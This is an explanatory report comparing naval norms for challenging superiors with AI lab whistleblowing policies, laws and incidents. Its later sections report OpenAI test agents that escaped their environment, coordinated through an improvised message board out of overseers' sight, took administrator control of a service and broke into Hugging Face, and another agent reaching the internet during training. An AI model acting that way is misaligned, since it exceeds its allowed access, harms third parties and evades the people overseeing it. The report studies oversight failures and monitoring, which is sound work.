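Two later accidents are weaker evidence about whether crews stay silent. USS *San Francisco* hit an underwater mountain at high speed in the Pacific in January 2005, killing one sailor and injuring many others. The Navy's investigation found that other charts on board showed a hazard in the area, and that the navigation team had not transferred it to the chart they were using. The crew had not checked those other charts for hazards, so junior crew members had no clear warning to press on the captain.

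USS *Connecticut* struck an uncharted seamount in the South China Sea in October 2021. The Navy judged that accident preventable too, and blamed poor navigation planning, watch team performance and risk management. As in the *San Francisco* case, the main findings are about people who did not check enough. Both crews had received the same training in a questioning attitude as the rest of the force.

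### A charge that low standards had become normal

USNI Blog's *The Culture Problem Surfaces From the Deep* quotes former submarine officer Christopher Brownfield's account of trying to qualify on USS *Hartford*. He failed a nuclear examination after five months of study. Before his second attempt, someone gave him a "study guide" that turned out to be the answer key. He handed it back and failed again. A fellow officer then told him that none of the others had passed honestly and advised him to swallow his pride. Brownfield complained to the ship's engineer and the executive officer. By his account, they did not believe him and dismissed his complaint, and senior members of the crew later falsified his scores to avoid attention from headquarters.

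If this is true, the crew had made a formality of qualification, which gives a junior sailor the standing to challenge an officer. The complaint also went up the chain of command and stopped there. Brownfield's account of the *Hartford* is first-hand, but he based his claim that the practice was common to most of the fleet on "whispered surveys" of colleagues at the submarine school, who are hardly a representative sample.

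The blogger who replied dismissed Brownfield's views on strategy and called him ignorant about the value of submarines, but he thought the charge was serious and urged the Secretary of Defense and the Navy's civilian leaders to look into it. He compared it with a surface fleet panel's warning that sailors who watch their leaders step over rust and damage for long enough come to regard it as the standard.

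Later events made the charge more plausible. In August 2014 the Associated Press reported that the Navy was expelling at least 34 sailors over a cheating ring at the nuclear training site in Charleston, which had gone undetected for at least seven years. The Navy learned of the cheating when a sailor who had been offered the answers reported it, and then acted firmly. But many people must have known about it during those seven years, and all of them had been taught about integrity.

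### What experiments show

Accident reports are a biased sample because investigators rarely study voyages that ended safely, whether somebody spoke up or everyone kept quiet. Researchers have tried to get better evidence by surveying teams and by staging mistakes in simulators, mostly in hospitals and aviation.

Much of this work starts from psychological safety, a team's shared belief that its members will not be punished or humiliated for speaking up. *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (Edmondson, 1999) studied 51 teams at a manufacturing company. Members answered questions such as whether their team held mistakes against people, and outsiders who dealt with the teams rated the teams' work. Teams with more psychological safety were more likely to ask for help, seek feedback and discuss errors, and teams that did these things performed better. Members' confidence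 in their team's ability did not predict these behaviors after controlling for psychological safety.

The study is influential, but it reports correlations from one company, and teams may come to feel safe because they perform well. It also didn't measure whether someone would contradict a boss in an emergency. The *Greeneville*'s sailors were proud of their ship and liked their captain, so they might well have scored highly on such a survey, yet their trust in him seems to have been part of the problem.

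Medical simulations come closer to the naval situation. Under the two-challenge rule, which hospitals borrowed from aviation, someone whose concern gets no adequate answer raises it again, and if that fails, takes stronger action or goes to someone more senior. This is a shorter version of the naval progression from a question to a report. In *Teaching Residents the Two-Challenge Rule*, Pian-Smith and colleagues (2009) put 40 trainee anaesthetists through a simulated case in which colleagues made questionable decisions, taught them the rule in a debriefing, and then ran a second case. Afterwards the trainees challenged senior doctors more often and more skilfully, but did not clearly improve at challenging a nurse. The study had no untrained comparison group, and the trainees had just learned what their teachers wanted to see.

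A randomised trial of 71 practising anaesthetists, who had all finished their training, had less encouraging results (Raemer et al., 2016, *Improving Anesthesiologists' Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room*). Some attended a workshop on speaking up before a simulated operation and others did not. The two groups did not differ significantly in how they spoke up. A trial this small could have missed a modest benefit, but it gives no support to the idea that one workshop changes how experienced professionals speak up.

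When the researchers asked what had held them back, the anaesthetists mentioned uncertainty about the problem, respect for the other person's experience, and worry about repercussions. The officer of the deck and the technician on the *Greeneville* described similar uncertainty and respect for experience. Having a set form of words and being able to get a second opinion helped the anaesthetists.

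Changing how the senior person behaves may do more. *Influence of Surgeon Behavior on Trainee Willingness to Speak Up* (Salazar et al., 2014) describes an experiment that randomly assigned 55 medical students to a senior surgeon who either encouraged or discouraged them before a simulated operation. When the surgeon then made a mistake, about 80 per cent of the encouraged students spoke up, compared with about 30 per cent of the others. The gap is probably smaller in real operating theatres, because students are easier to influence than experienced staff and no patient was at risk. Still, the result fits the case of the *Greeneville*, where an offhand remark from the captain seems to have settled everyone's doubts.

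Aviation has the longest experience of training people to challenge their superiors. Airlines introduced crew resource management around 1980, after accidents in which junior crew members had noticed a problem but failed to get the captain to act on it. The training teaches crews to use all the information in the cockpit, including the co-pilot's objections. Salas, Wilson, Burke and colleagues (2006), in *Does Crew Resource Management Training Work?*, reviewed 28 published evaluations from aviation and other industries. Trainees liked the courses, but the results for learning and behaviour were mixed, and the reviewers could not tell whether the training had made anyone safer. O'Connor and colleagues (2008) pooled 16 evaluations and found large effects on attitudes and behaviour.

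Both reviews had the same difficulty measuring the training's effect on accidents. Airline crashes are so rare that an evaluator would need an enormous number of flights to detect a difference, and once regulators require the training, no untrained crews are left for comparison. It is reasonable to believe that the training helps, since crews behave differently after it, but nobody has shown how many accidents it prevented.

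### Does the culture explain the Navy's record?

Bierly and Spender (1995), in *Culture and High Reliability Organizations*, argue that people trained to speak up do so when it counts. They were responding to the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that accidents are bound to happen in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, meaning that a fault in one part spreads quickly to the others. A nuclear submarine seems to fit that description. Bierly and Spender argue that submariners' shared training, experience and values work alongside the formal hierarchy, so that strict rank and open challenge support each other and people notice and correct errors before they spread.

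The explanation is plausible, but it comes from a case study of a single organisation. The Navy also had a stable reactor design, hand-picked officers, long-serving leaders and outside inspectors, all of which may have contributed to its record. The record alone can't separate their effects from the culture's. If no ship has had a reactor accident, accident records also can't show whether ships with a better culture have fewer of them.

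Other fleets offer only a rough comparison with the American nuclear fleet. Soviet nuclear submarines had several fatal reactor accidents, including one on K-19 in 1961, but the Soviet Navy also had different reactors, shipyards and safety standards, so the contrast is little evidence of whether sailors spoke up. The American surface fleet, which had deadly collisions in 2017, is closer in culture and law, but its crews are larger, its work is different, and most of its sailors never went through nuclear training.

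The best comparison may be between a submarine's engine room and its control room. The officers who drive the ship have nearly all qualified on the reactor too, and they learned the same principles. Yet the reactors have run for decades without an accident, while submarines commanded by nuclear-trained captains have sunk a fishing vessel and hit underwater mountains. If training in forceful backup were enough, the control room should do about as well as the engine room. Some of the difference arises because the ocean is less predictable than a reactor. The engine room also reports separately to Naval Reactors and has more examinations and more detailed procedures. The NTSB found that the *Greeneville*'s squadron had not given the submarine a formal tactical examination since 1998, because it was outside the normal deployment cycle. A senior officer of the Pacific submarine force said that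 a closer look at basic practices on board would probably have revealed warning signs.

The force's history with flooding also suggests that outside checks matter. According to the Navy's 2003 statement to Congress on SUBSAFE, the certification programme that followed the loss of the *Thresher*, the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963. It has lost one since, the *Scorpion*, which was not SUBSAFE-certified. Submarine design improved considerably over the same years, so SUBSAFE doesn't explain the whole drop in losses. But the programme relies on records, tests and independent approval, so it works even when the most junior person doesn't speak up.

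## What may, and must, AI lab staff do when they see a safety problem?

A sailor who thinks an order is wrong has a duty to object and a written procedure for doing so. An engineer at a frontier AI lab has a company policy, an anonymous reporting line and, depending on her job and country, some legal protection against retaliation. Companies and legislators wrote most of the rules for AI labs after spring 2024, when the public learned what OpenAI required of departing employees.

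### Agreements not to criticise

A little-known OpenAI rule required departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company, or lose the equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, refused to sign. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) write in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that the agreement would have bound him for life and that he put nearly $2 million at risk. OpenAI backed down after press coverage in May 2024, and The Information reports that the company has since removed the rule.

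The agreement applied to departing staff, but it probably made others careful too, since anyone who expected to leave one day with valuable shares had a reason not to become known as a critic.

In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower law did not help because it protects people who report breaches of the law, while the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism about risk. According to Whistleblowers Blog's *Open Letter from OpenAI Employees Highlights Concerns Around Oversight and Whistleblower Protections*, they also asked for anonymous channels to the board and regulators, a culture of open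 criticism, and no retaliation against people who go public.

Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that Kokotajlo made only one specific complaint in the accompanying *New York Times* article, which was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied this. Platformer allowed that the agreements might have forbidden the signatories to say more. That is plausible, but outsiders still had no way to judge how serious the problems were.

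According to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024), OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a board-led Safety and Security Committee. The hotline was then about two months old.

In July 2024, anonymous whistleblowers asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, to investigate OpenAI's agreements with employees, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. They alleged that the agreements could have penalised workers who took concerns to federal regulators, and required workers to give up their right to federal whistleblower payments, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*, which relays *The Washington Post*. Senator Grassley (2024), an Iowa Republican, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the agreements might be stifling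 protected disclosures to the government. He introduced a bill on the subject the following year.

### Two procedures at OpenAI

OpenAI's October 2024 policy gave staff a "responsibility to speak up" if they suspected or observed misconduct (OpenAI, 2024). The version revised on 12 January 2026 covers employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company, and it separates misconduct from what OpenAI calls AI safety concerns (OpenAI, 2026).

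OpenAI expects staff to report misconduct, meaning behaviour that breaks the law or company policy or creates a workplace health and safety risk. It asks them to report even when they are unsure whether the behaviour qualifies. They can go to a manager, the human resources or legal department, the Compliance team, security investigators, or the Integrity Line, which accepts anonymous reports by voice or in writing. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report within two business days and gives an update within 30 days unless circumstances are unusual. An investigator collects documents, interviews people and decides whether someone broke a rule. In cases such as alleged retaliation, the company may check on the reporter 30 to 45 days after the investigation closes.

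An AI safety concern is a good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, third parties or society. Examples include gaps in the launch process, weak defences against a known misuse, and failure to follow the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for managing severe risks. OpenAI "encourages" staff to raise these concerns, mainly in ordinary research and product discussions. If those discussions are not dealing with a concern, it asks staff to take it further, and they can then go to Compliance or use the Integrity Line.

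OpenAI sensibly explains the difference by saying that safety questions need a lot of context and that the people working on a model are often the best ones to settle them. A watch team handles most challenges on the spot for the same reason. But an employee who escalates a safety concern gets a weaker process than one who reports a false expense claim. OpenAI states that the safety process is not a formal investigation. Compliance consults experts and checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. It may conclude that they are and leave the decision alone, or take the matter to senior leaders, an internal Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. An anonymous reporter hears when the review has ended, but the policy sets no deadline and does not guarantee an explanation of the outcome.

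Meier, the Navy-trained operator, would expect a supervisor to do more and explain why the challenged order is correct before work continues. OpenAI's procedure checks whether the decision was made properly, so an employee who thinks well-informed executives have made a dangerous choice can have her concern rejected at this stage without anyone answering her argument.

It can also be hard to tell which of the two procedures applies. Failure to follow the Preparedness Framework is an AI safety concern, but an intentional breach of a safety policy is misconduct. An employee who finds that a team skipped a required test may not know whether the team meant to skip it. It would be better to report it as possible misconduct, because that procedure has deadlines and an investigator.

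The list of misconduct also includes unauthorised disclosure to outsiders, including leaks to the press. So OpenAI expects staff to report a colleague who leaks a document about a dangerous model, but only asks and encourages them to report the danger. This difference is probably unintended, since most corporate codes treat leaks this way. The Navy's experience gives some reason to doubt that the stronger wording changes what people do.

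OpenAI forbids retaliation against anyone who raises a concern in good faith, which requires only a reasonable belief. Its definition of retaliation includes dismissal, demotion and deliberate isolation, but excludes "honest feedback or performance management". Managers need to be able to criticise poor work, but an employee who gets a bad review soon after raising a concern may find it hard to prove the two are connected.

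The policy also protects someone who refuses to take part in misconduct, which is the closest it comes to covering the watchstander who will not start the pump. It does not mention refusing to work on something that is legal and within company policy but seems unsafe. It also does not give staff stop authority, the recognised power to halt an activity without first getting a superior's consent.

Staff may go to an outside authority at any time without telling the company. OpenAI lists the SEC, other federal agencies, Congress and a hotline run by California's attorney general. This freedom does not extend to newspapers or to third-party evaluators, which are outside organisations such as METR that a lab allows to test its models or examine its practices. When it announced its revised policy, OpenAI (2026) said that it still distinguishes between raising concerns and revealing trade secrets,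 which confidentiality agreements forbid current and former employees to do, except in legally protected disclosures. This distinction is central to the dispute over three dismissals in October 2026 that KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) covers.

### Anthropic's channel for breaches of its own policy

Anthropic's main published reporting channel covers breaches of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which sets out how the company assesses and limits catastrophic risks from its models. A senior employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer carries out the policy. The company commits in the policy to a process through which staff can report possible noncompliance, anonymously or by name.

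Staff can send a report to the officer or to at least one executive who does not work under the officer. They must also be able to send reports about the officer's own conduct to a board member. This resembles, on a smaller scale, the Navy's line to Naval Reactors, which also lets information bypass the person it might embarrass. The company's channel is less independent because the executive and the officer work for the same company and share its commercial interests.

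Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, correct substantiated problems and record each report with its findings. The board receives quarterly updates on all reports, including unsubstantiated ones, and prompt notice of any substantiated breach that involves a material safety risk. Anthropic says it "may" also tell the public about such a breach. These commitments do not require employees to report problems. The company also promises not to impose non-disparagement terms that would discourage people from raising safety concerns in public, and not to stop anyone from disclosing that such a clause exists.

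Staff also need information to notice a breach. The company shares the full text of its periodic risk reports with at least 200 employees, and a lightly edited version with everyone who has regular clearance. About once a year, it also hires an outside party to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. This check can find a breach that nobody reported, but it does not cover whether the safety decisions were good.

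Anthropic handles other safety worries separately. Its *Voluntary Commitments* mention an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its services and a general forum for suggesting safety improvements. When Anthropic first published its policy on reporting breaches, AIWI, the Berlin-based AI Whistleblower Initiative, cautioned that it was not a complete whistleblowing policy. Other policies, not public at the time, covered ordinary lawbreaking and other misconduct. AIWI also read the breach-reporting policy as open to research partners and evaluation organisations. Anthropic (2026) posted an update in March that added channels and let employees ask informally whether something might be a breach, an easier step than a formal report when they only sense a problem.

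The three published procedures compare as follows.

| | OpenAI: misconduct | OpenAI: AI safety concern | Anthropic: breach of scaling policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may report | Employees, interns, contractors and other service providers | The same people | Staff; possibly some research partners |
| To whom | Manager, several departments or the Integrity Line | Colleagues and managers first, then Compliance or the Integrity Line | The Responsible Scaling Officer or another executive; a board member if the officer is the subject |
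| Anonymous reports | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Promised reply | Acknowledgement in about two business days, update within 30 days | Notice that the review has ended, with no deadline | Prompt investigation, with no deadline |
| Duty or option | Expected | Asked and encouraged | Option |

Less is public about Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. In December 2025, Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* described OpenAI as the only major company that had published its policy and said Anthropic was about to publish its own. Google's general code of conduct has for years urged employees to speak up when something isn't right, but it can't replace a procedure that tells a researcher whom to contact about a dangerous test result. AIWI had campaigned for all the companies to publish their policies, and The Information reported that one of them, which AIWI did not name, responded with a cease-and-desist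 letter.

Publishing a policy doesn't show that it works. AIWI, a campaigning organisation, says it has evidence that many AI employees do not know, understand or trust their employers' policies. Karl Koch, who speaks for the campaign, wants labs to release statistics on how often staff use the channels and what happens to the reports. According to Transformer, OpenAI had not committed to this by December 2025. A low number of reports might mean either few problems or little trust, but the statistics would still show how often a report led to a change.

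An employee also can't necessarily enforce a company's promises in court. AIWI explains that American technology firms usually employ people "at will", so the firms can dismiss them for almost any lawful reason, and that an internal policy rarely changes this. It adds that people who reported internally account for over 90 per cent of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws, and suggests that internal reporting may increase the risk of retaliation. Most people who report anything probably tell their employer first, so the figure can't establish that internal reporting increases the risk, but it does show that reporting internally doesn't always prevent retaliation.

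### California: who is covered, and for what

In September 2025, California enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which responds to part of the 2024 letter. It applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. It has special whistleblower rules for "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a model escaping its developer's control and injuring someone.

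A company may not retaliate against a covered employee, or use a contract to silence her, if she has reasonable cause to believe that it has broken the Act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety through a catastrophic risk. The Act defines such a risk, roughly, as a foreseeable chance that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The danger need not involve a breach of the law. The employee may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with the power to investigate or fix the problem. The Act does not protect disclosures to journalists.

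Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must also let covered employees report these matters anonymously through an internal process. They must update the reporter on the investigation every month and share the reports with officers and directors at least quarterly. OpenAI's policy does not include monthly updates for AI safety concerns, so covered employees there have a stronger claim to updates under the statute than under the company's own rules.

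Suppose an engineer on a product team learns that colleagues ran the safety tests for next week's launch on an older version of the model. She is probably not a covered employee under SB 53, because assessing risk isn't her job. But SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. If the company's framework commits it to testing the version it releases, the launch would break the law, and California's general whistleblower statute protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of law to the government or to a suitable person at work. If the framework doesn't include that commitment, the launch may be dangerous but legal, and she would have little protection outside company policy. SB 53 would protect a colleague on the risk team who reported the same danger, provided it was serious enough to count as catastrophic.

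*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. "Illusion" seems too strong for the risk specialists, who gained something that ordinary whistleblower law did not give them. It better fits the engineer and contractors, whom the special rules leave out. The *Greeneville*'s off-duty sonar technician noticed something while helping out in the sonar room, which shows that useful doubts can come from people who aren't assigned to look for problems.

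### Europe: more people, but mostly breaches of law

In the European Union, the AI Act extends the general whistleblower directive of 2019 to reports of breaches of the Act. The directive protects more kinds of people than SB 53 does. According to the European appendix to OpenAI's policy, they include former employees, job applicants, contractors, suppliers, shareholders and volunteers. People can be protected even if they are wrong about the law. Companies with 50 or more workers must have an internal reporting channel, acknowledge reports within seven days and give feedback within three months. People may also report directly to a national or EU authority.

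Going public can also be protected, unlike under SB 53. According to the same appendix, it is protected when the reporter has already told the company or an authority and nobody took appropriate action in time. It is also protected when she reasonably believes that the public interest is in imminent or manifest danger, that an authority would expose her to retaliation, or that someone may destroy the evidence. These conditions resemble naval escalation, in which a more drastic step becomes acceptable once a milder one has failed or there is no time for it.

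The directive's main gap is the one the 2024 signatories described. It protects reports of breaches of EU law, but not reports of danger as such. The AI Act narrows this gap by requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. A lab that ignores a serious danger may therefore be breaking the Act, although the person reporting it could find it difficult to say how far the lab is legally required to reduce the risk.

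National rules can go further. OpenAI notes that in Ireland reportable wrongdoing includes gross mismanagement and actions that endanger health, safety or the environment. British law, which matters for Google DeepMind's staff in London, also covers danger to anyone's health or safety, even when no law is broken. Like the EU's protections, these give people a right to report but not a general duty to do so.

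### The bill in Congress

The United States has no federal whistleblower law specifically for AI companies. Senator Grassley introduced the Artificial Intelligence Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with bipartisan support. The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reported on 5 November that the bill was still pending. In late September Grassley had tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a Senate procedure that a single objection can block.

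The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their job. They could report breaches of federal law on AI, security weaknesses that might let outsiders steal AI technology, and a company's failure to respond appropriately to a specific danger that AI may pose to public safety. The last of these would give the engineer with the outdated tests a much better case than she would have under SB 53. She would need only a reasonable belief that such a failure had occurred.

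The bill would still leave some gaps. A worry too vague to count as a "specific" danger might not qualify, and early worries are often vague. The bill also offers no reward for reporting, unlike the SEC's programme for securities fraud, and a reward can matter to someone whose career in a small industry may be over. Sayidali and colleagues want Congress to expand the current proposals before passing them.

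The Information reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and others lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that the protections could expose trade secrets. The concern has some basis, since a report about a model's dangers may well contain details that a competitor or a foreign government would want. But it is a better reason to control who receives the reports than to leave out the protections.

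The FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules, according to the office of one of its backers, cited in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The federal rules would include incident reporting and outside audits. It is unclear whether SB 53's protections for staff would survive.

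## What happened when lab staff raised concerns internally?

Labs don't publish their staff's internal warnings. The public usually learns of one after an accident or a leak to a journalist, and OpenAI has had several of both. Nearly all the detailed cases come from OpenAI, and they probably include more failures than a fair sample of its decisions would.

### An answer about the schedule

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI model that uses software tools to carry out a task in many steps. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some of the usual safeguards off. The test environment should have kept the agents off the internet, and nobody instructed them to attack a real company.

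Months earlier, two employees had emailed top executives to say that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time, according to *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security*, a late September *New York Times* story by Frenkel, Volz and Freedman. The employees said the company added no security measures afterwards.

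The reporters saw the messages, so there is little doubt about the warning or the answer. It is less certain whether anything changed as a result, because the only evidence is the word of two anonymous sources. The reporters disclose that their newspaper is suing OpenAI over copyright.

The executives did reply to the employees' technical claim, but the reported answer was about the timetable. They could have argued that a closed environment needs less monitoring because nothing can leave it. That would have turned out to be wrong, but the employees could have disputed it. The employees could say little in response to a release date, and it was not the technical explanation that Meier would expect from a supervisor.

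In hindsight, the two employees seem to have pointed to roughly the right gap in monitoring, months early, though they may have wanted a different kind of monitoring. According to its August 2026 technical report on the breach, OpenAI had long monitored its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but mainly when its own staff used them for coding, and less in research work. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI made it about an incident it already understood.

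Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesman, told the reporters that the company took all security reports and concerns seriously and had internal channels for safety issues. He said it also recognised a need to move faster on security and had slowed some AI development. His published reply doesn't address the emails. Pointing to the channels also doesn't help much, because these employees reached someone senior without trouble and had difficulty only after their message arrived.

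Other staff described similar experiences to the reporters. They said colleagues had raised worries about testing for months and had asked about weaknesses in OpenAI's software for managing day-to-day safety, but the company brushed the questions aside or acted on them too slowly. These are different complaints, since a slow response means somebody eventually agreed.

The full version of the story that DT Next carried also describes how OpenAI treated outsiders who brought it bad news. In July, the security company Hacktron told OpenAI that it had found a way into the company's systems. Dane Stuckey, the chief information security officer, wrote in a shared chat channel that it was "pretty sad" that the researchers had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. According to employees, Stuckey and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made many of the day-to-day decisions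 about security. Kelvington's warning to naval officers applies here, because an employee who read Stuckey's message might well have decided not to report the next problem.

In September another group of researchers reported a flaw that could expose a user's private chats. Their report made no progress in the official system until one of them, who knew whom to contact, approached Stuckey and some friends at the company, all of whom responded well.

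In the naval progression from a question to a report, the two employees had made a recommendation and received an unsatisfactory answer. A sailor would next have objected outright, saying the tests should wait until the monitoring was in place, and then asked someone higher to decide. The employees had already written to top executives, so the next level up was the board and its Safety and Security Committee. Nobody has said publicly whether they took their concerns there.

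They would also have had a weaker case than the watchstander with the pump procedure, because OpenAI does not seem to have had a rule against testing a model without adequate monitoring. Without such a rule, an employee has to set her judgement against that of an executive who also has a launch date to meet.

Complaints about release pressure at OpenAI go back at least two years. Futurism's *We basically failed at the process*, titled with an insider's verdict, reported in 2024 that the company had rushed the safety testing of its GPT-4o model. American labs then tested their own models and passed the results to the federal government, so a rushed test also weakened the information that officials received. The 2024 complaint and the 2026 emails came from different people and concerned different models, so they are less likely to reflect one person's grievance. But employees who thought the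 schedule was reasonable had no reason to talk to a reporter.

### What staff saw before the breach

The two emails were about a general weakness. OpenAI's technical report also gives the dates of three occasions before the breach when people at the company saw specific signs of trouble. The agents had found a way to leave messages for one another on an internal software service, which the company calls an improvised message board.

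| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What they decided |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI's chronology gives no decision and nobody whom the team told |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to a hacking test and found the message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
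| 5 July | The software service had failed, and responders found that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of it | They took the service offline and, by the next day, had blocked the known weaknesses |
| 6–7 July | Leaders in charge of incident response did not see that the message board existed or why it mattered | OpenAI told the service's maker about the flaw, and the tests resumed |
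| 11–13 July | OpenAI did not notice that its agents were inside Hugging Face | None |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in the day before | OpenAI contacted it as a customer, to ask about the effect on its own data |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led responders to stolen Hugging Face credentials | OpenAI stopped the tests and informed Hugging Face; it told the public on 21 July |

The responders knew about the message board on 27 June. More than a week later, its existence and significance "were not apparent", in OpenAI's words, to the leaders responsible for incident response. This could mean that nobody told them or that they overlooked a mention in a log. Either way, the people with the power to keep the tests shut down were making decisions without knowing something their own staff had found.

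The on-call decision was less careless than it now looks. A test of hacking skill will produce some activity that looks like hacking, so the responders had an innocent explanation. The team in May had seen a different kind of work, and connecting the two would have been hard. OpenAI says that unexpected behaviour by agents does not always fit the usual categories of safety and security incident. The responders in July seem to have treated the problem mainly as a software fault. They fixed it quickly and reported it properly to the software's maker, but they didn't ask what the agents would do next.

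The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* goes further than the company did. OpenAI said only that some of the signals "could have triggered an earlier response", which would not necessarily have been enough. The company responded on 5 July by taking the service down, but the agents still reached the internet three days later through a previously unknown flaw. The best chance of preventing the breach was probably to keep the tests off after 5 July until somebody understood why the agents were cooperating, and leaders needed to know about the message board to do that.

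The Next Web's claim that OpenAI knew in late May is also a little misleading, because only one team knew. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) is more accurate in saying that the company missed some signs and failed to act on others.

OpenAI's chronology doesn't mention anyone who wanted to stop the tests and lost the argument. So unlike the two emails, this was a failure of the questioning attitude rather than of forceful backup. Like the fire control technician on the *Greeneville*, who had the correct figure, the on-call staff saw a real warning sign and judged it harmless.

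Under naval norms, staff would have reported the warning sign to a senior person before deciding whether it mattered. The *Greeneville*'s 4,000-yard rule was meant to prompt such reports. The May team should have sent one as soon as it saw agents on the internet without permission. In June, the on-call staff should have woken somebody, even if they believed their own explanation.

OpenAI has since written rules on when an alert must be escalated, and an incident in September was an early test of them. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, an agent in a training run got on to the internet on 20 September, the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the run stopped about two and a half hours later. That is far faster than the weeks it took in May and June, but much longer than the 30 minutes after which teams are expected, under the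 August rules, to pause something they cannot clear, though Mint does not say when anyone began to review the alert.

### The user nobody reported to the police

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems flagged a ChatGPT user in Canada who had described scenes of gun violence over several days. About a dozen employees debated what to do. According to The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026), some thought the messages might point to real violence and urged leaders to alert the Canadian police. The leaders decided against it, and OpenAI banned the account. In February 2026 the user, an 18-year-old, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a school, and then killed herself. She had opened a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI says it discovered only after the shooting.

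OpenAI acknowledges that it considered contacting the police. According to The Independent's *OpenAI employees raised alarm about mass shooting suspect months ago*, the company said it refers a user to the police when there is an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, and that it had found no credible or imminent planning. OpenAI also said it weighs users' privacy and the distress an unnecessary police visit can cause a family.

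Published accounts disagree about who made the decision. The Journal reports that the leaders did, after staff had urged them to act. Fortune (2026) reports that the dozen staff themselves decided not to alert the authorities. The difference matters for the comparison with the Navy. Staff who still disagreed had reason to keep challenging the decision if the leaders had overruled them, but not if the staff had persuaded each other, perhaps wrongly.

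On 2 September 2026, students, teachers and a principal filed 30 complaints against OpenAI and Sam Altman in a federal court in San Francisco, adding to seven that families had filed in April. According to *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026), their main new allegation is that OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the police, but was overruled by the global affairs team, which handles public relations and politics. One complaint alleges that Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, or someone under him made the decision and that Altman ratified it. The plaintiff makes this claim "on information and belief", meaning that they think it is true but can't yet prove it.

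Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original decision or that the investigators report to Lehane. The investigators and the legal department report to Kwon. He also denied that politics or public relations played any part. In the statements that Bond and Claims Journal (2026) quote, he does not say whether the investigators recommended a referral, which the court may eventually establish. The plaintiffs also claim that either the risk of deaths "never factored into the calculation" or OpenAI accepted it to protect its brand. The first possibility is hard to reconcile with a dozen employees having debated that risk.

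The disagreement may have been about the word "imminent" in OpenAI's test. Even if the investigators did find a credible threat, it also had to be imminent, and the shooting came eight months later. On a literal reading, the leaders may have applied the rule correctly. But a rule that excludes a credible threat because nobody knows the date looks badly designed, and staff who objected to the outcome would have done better to challenge the rule.

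Burnham's crew could send a doubtful procedure for review. The staff had already made their recommendation in June 2025, so in naval terms their next step was to ask for a written explanation, then for a review of the threshold by someone who had not made the decision. Under the Naval Reactors rule on critical decisions, the head of the investigations team would probably have had to agree to the decision from the start.

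Neither step would have guaranteed a call to the police, since a naval commander who had listened properly could have come to the same conclusion. A call might not have prevented the shooting either. The police already knew the user, had visited her home several times over her mental health, and had once temporarily removed guns from it. It's also unclear how many similar debates OpenAI's staff had about users who never hurt anyone. If there were hundreds, one bad result is weaker evidence about the quality of the decisions.

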